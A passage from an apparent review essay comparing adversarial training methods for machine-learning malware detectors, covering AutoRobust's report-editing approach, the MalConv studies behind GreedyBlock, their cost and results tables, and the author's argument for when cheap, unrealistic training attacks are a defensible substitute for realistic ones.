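| AutoRobust | 0.0% / 1.6% | 0.0% / 0.5% |

Accuracy on unaltered reports stayed at about 99%. Gradient-based training barely helped, which agrees with the results for Windows malware and MalGuise.

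Editing reports made the method practical. Running a program in the sandbox takes 150 seconds, and the attacker needs a new report after every change. With 50,000 changes per round, 15 rounds would take about 3.6 years, and with 200,000 they would take about 14. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues put the average at seven years, compared with 45 hours for editing the reports. They point out that this favours the defender, who needs only the features a real edit would produce, while an attacker has to build a working program.

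The drawback is that nobody built the thousands of altered programs that the reports describe. The researchers modified the sandbox's monitoring software to show that such changes are possible, and checked a handful of cases by hand.

AutoRobust also comes with a theoretical guarantee that if an attacker earns 1 for each evasion and 0 for each failed attempt, the best possible attacker's average reward equals the model's failure rate. The guarantee holds only for that best attacker, which reinforcement learning may not find. The 0% result also covers only the permitted edits. Malware that recognises a sandbox and hides its malicious behaviour would remove entries from the report, a kind of edit that AutoRobust's training never included. The detectors in *REPLICANT* likewise lost most of their protection against code they had not trained on.

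### Broken files that trained a better detector

Two studies of MalConv suggest that training examples don't have to be valid. The earlier one, *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023), trained it on working programs altered by three attacks, which replace instructions with equivalent ones, move pieces of code around, or add bytes to the end of the file. At the speed of earlier work, the instruction-replacing attack alone would have taken about 31 years to produce one full round of training examples. The researchers reduced this to days by using faster code, weaker versions of the attacks and over 140 parallel workers.

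Training on edits that keep a program working is not enough if the edits are chosen at random. Training on randomly moved code reduced the code-moving attack's success from 90% to 78%, while training on moves chosen to fool the model reduced it to 13%.

In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024), Lucas, Lin and colleagues stopped requiring the altered training files to work. Their method, GreedyBlock, overwrites the most influential parts of a file with bytes chosen to fool the model, which usually breaks the program. An earlier version scattered these bytes through the file, but GreedyBlock puts them in continuous blocks, as the code-moving and byte-adding attacks do. The table shows the best model from each kind of training, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

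| Training examples | Success of the strongest attack | Unaltered malware caught | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary files only | 99% | 96% | Not given |
| Working files from all three attacks | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
| Broken files, scattered bytes | 79% | 76% | 2 days |
| Broken files, blocks of bytes | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

The comparison makes GreedyBlock look somewhat better than it is. Lucas and colleagues picked the best of 375 models by attacking them with the same 100 malicious programs that they used for the final results, while the earlier study had only 39 models to choose from. The 11 days also exclude the several months it took to attack all 375 models. GreedyBlock also randomly hides parts of the input during training and alters fewer files at a time, so the blocks may not be the only reason it did better. Still, a model trained only on broken files resisted attacks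 by working programs, probably in large part because of how the altered bytes were arranged.

### When the cheap substitute is defensible

I think training against an unrealistic attack that takes little compute is reasonable when the attack changes the same features as the realistic one, in roughly the same direction and at least as far. Whether the attack produces valid examples matters less. GreedyBlock's changes matched the realistic attack's better than MOEVA's did, even though GreedyBlock produced broken files and MOEVA produced feature vectors that satisfied the domain's rules. A norm budget borrowed from image research gives no reason to expect such a match.

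A defender needs some realistic examples to check for a match and to test the finished model, because a good score against PGD is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks. AIMED could produce 1,000 realistic examples in about 13 hours. But a defender who can generate that many can probably generate enough to train on, since 1,500 were enough to raise the malware detector's score from 76.3% to 95.2%.

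A substitute is most justified when each realistic example takes minutes to make or when training needs millions of them. Even then, PGD is rarely the best choice for malware. AutoRobust and GreedyBlock both avoided building working programs by imitating what real edits do to the model's input, and both did far better than alternatives that needed less computation. Protection carries over unevenly from one kind of edit to another, so the defender still has to repeat the test when attackers adopt a new kind. Lucas and colleagues report that training on moved code cut the success rate of the instruction-replacing attack from 26% to 13%, but training on replaced instructions left the byte-adding attack about as successful as before.
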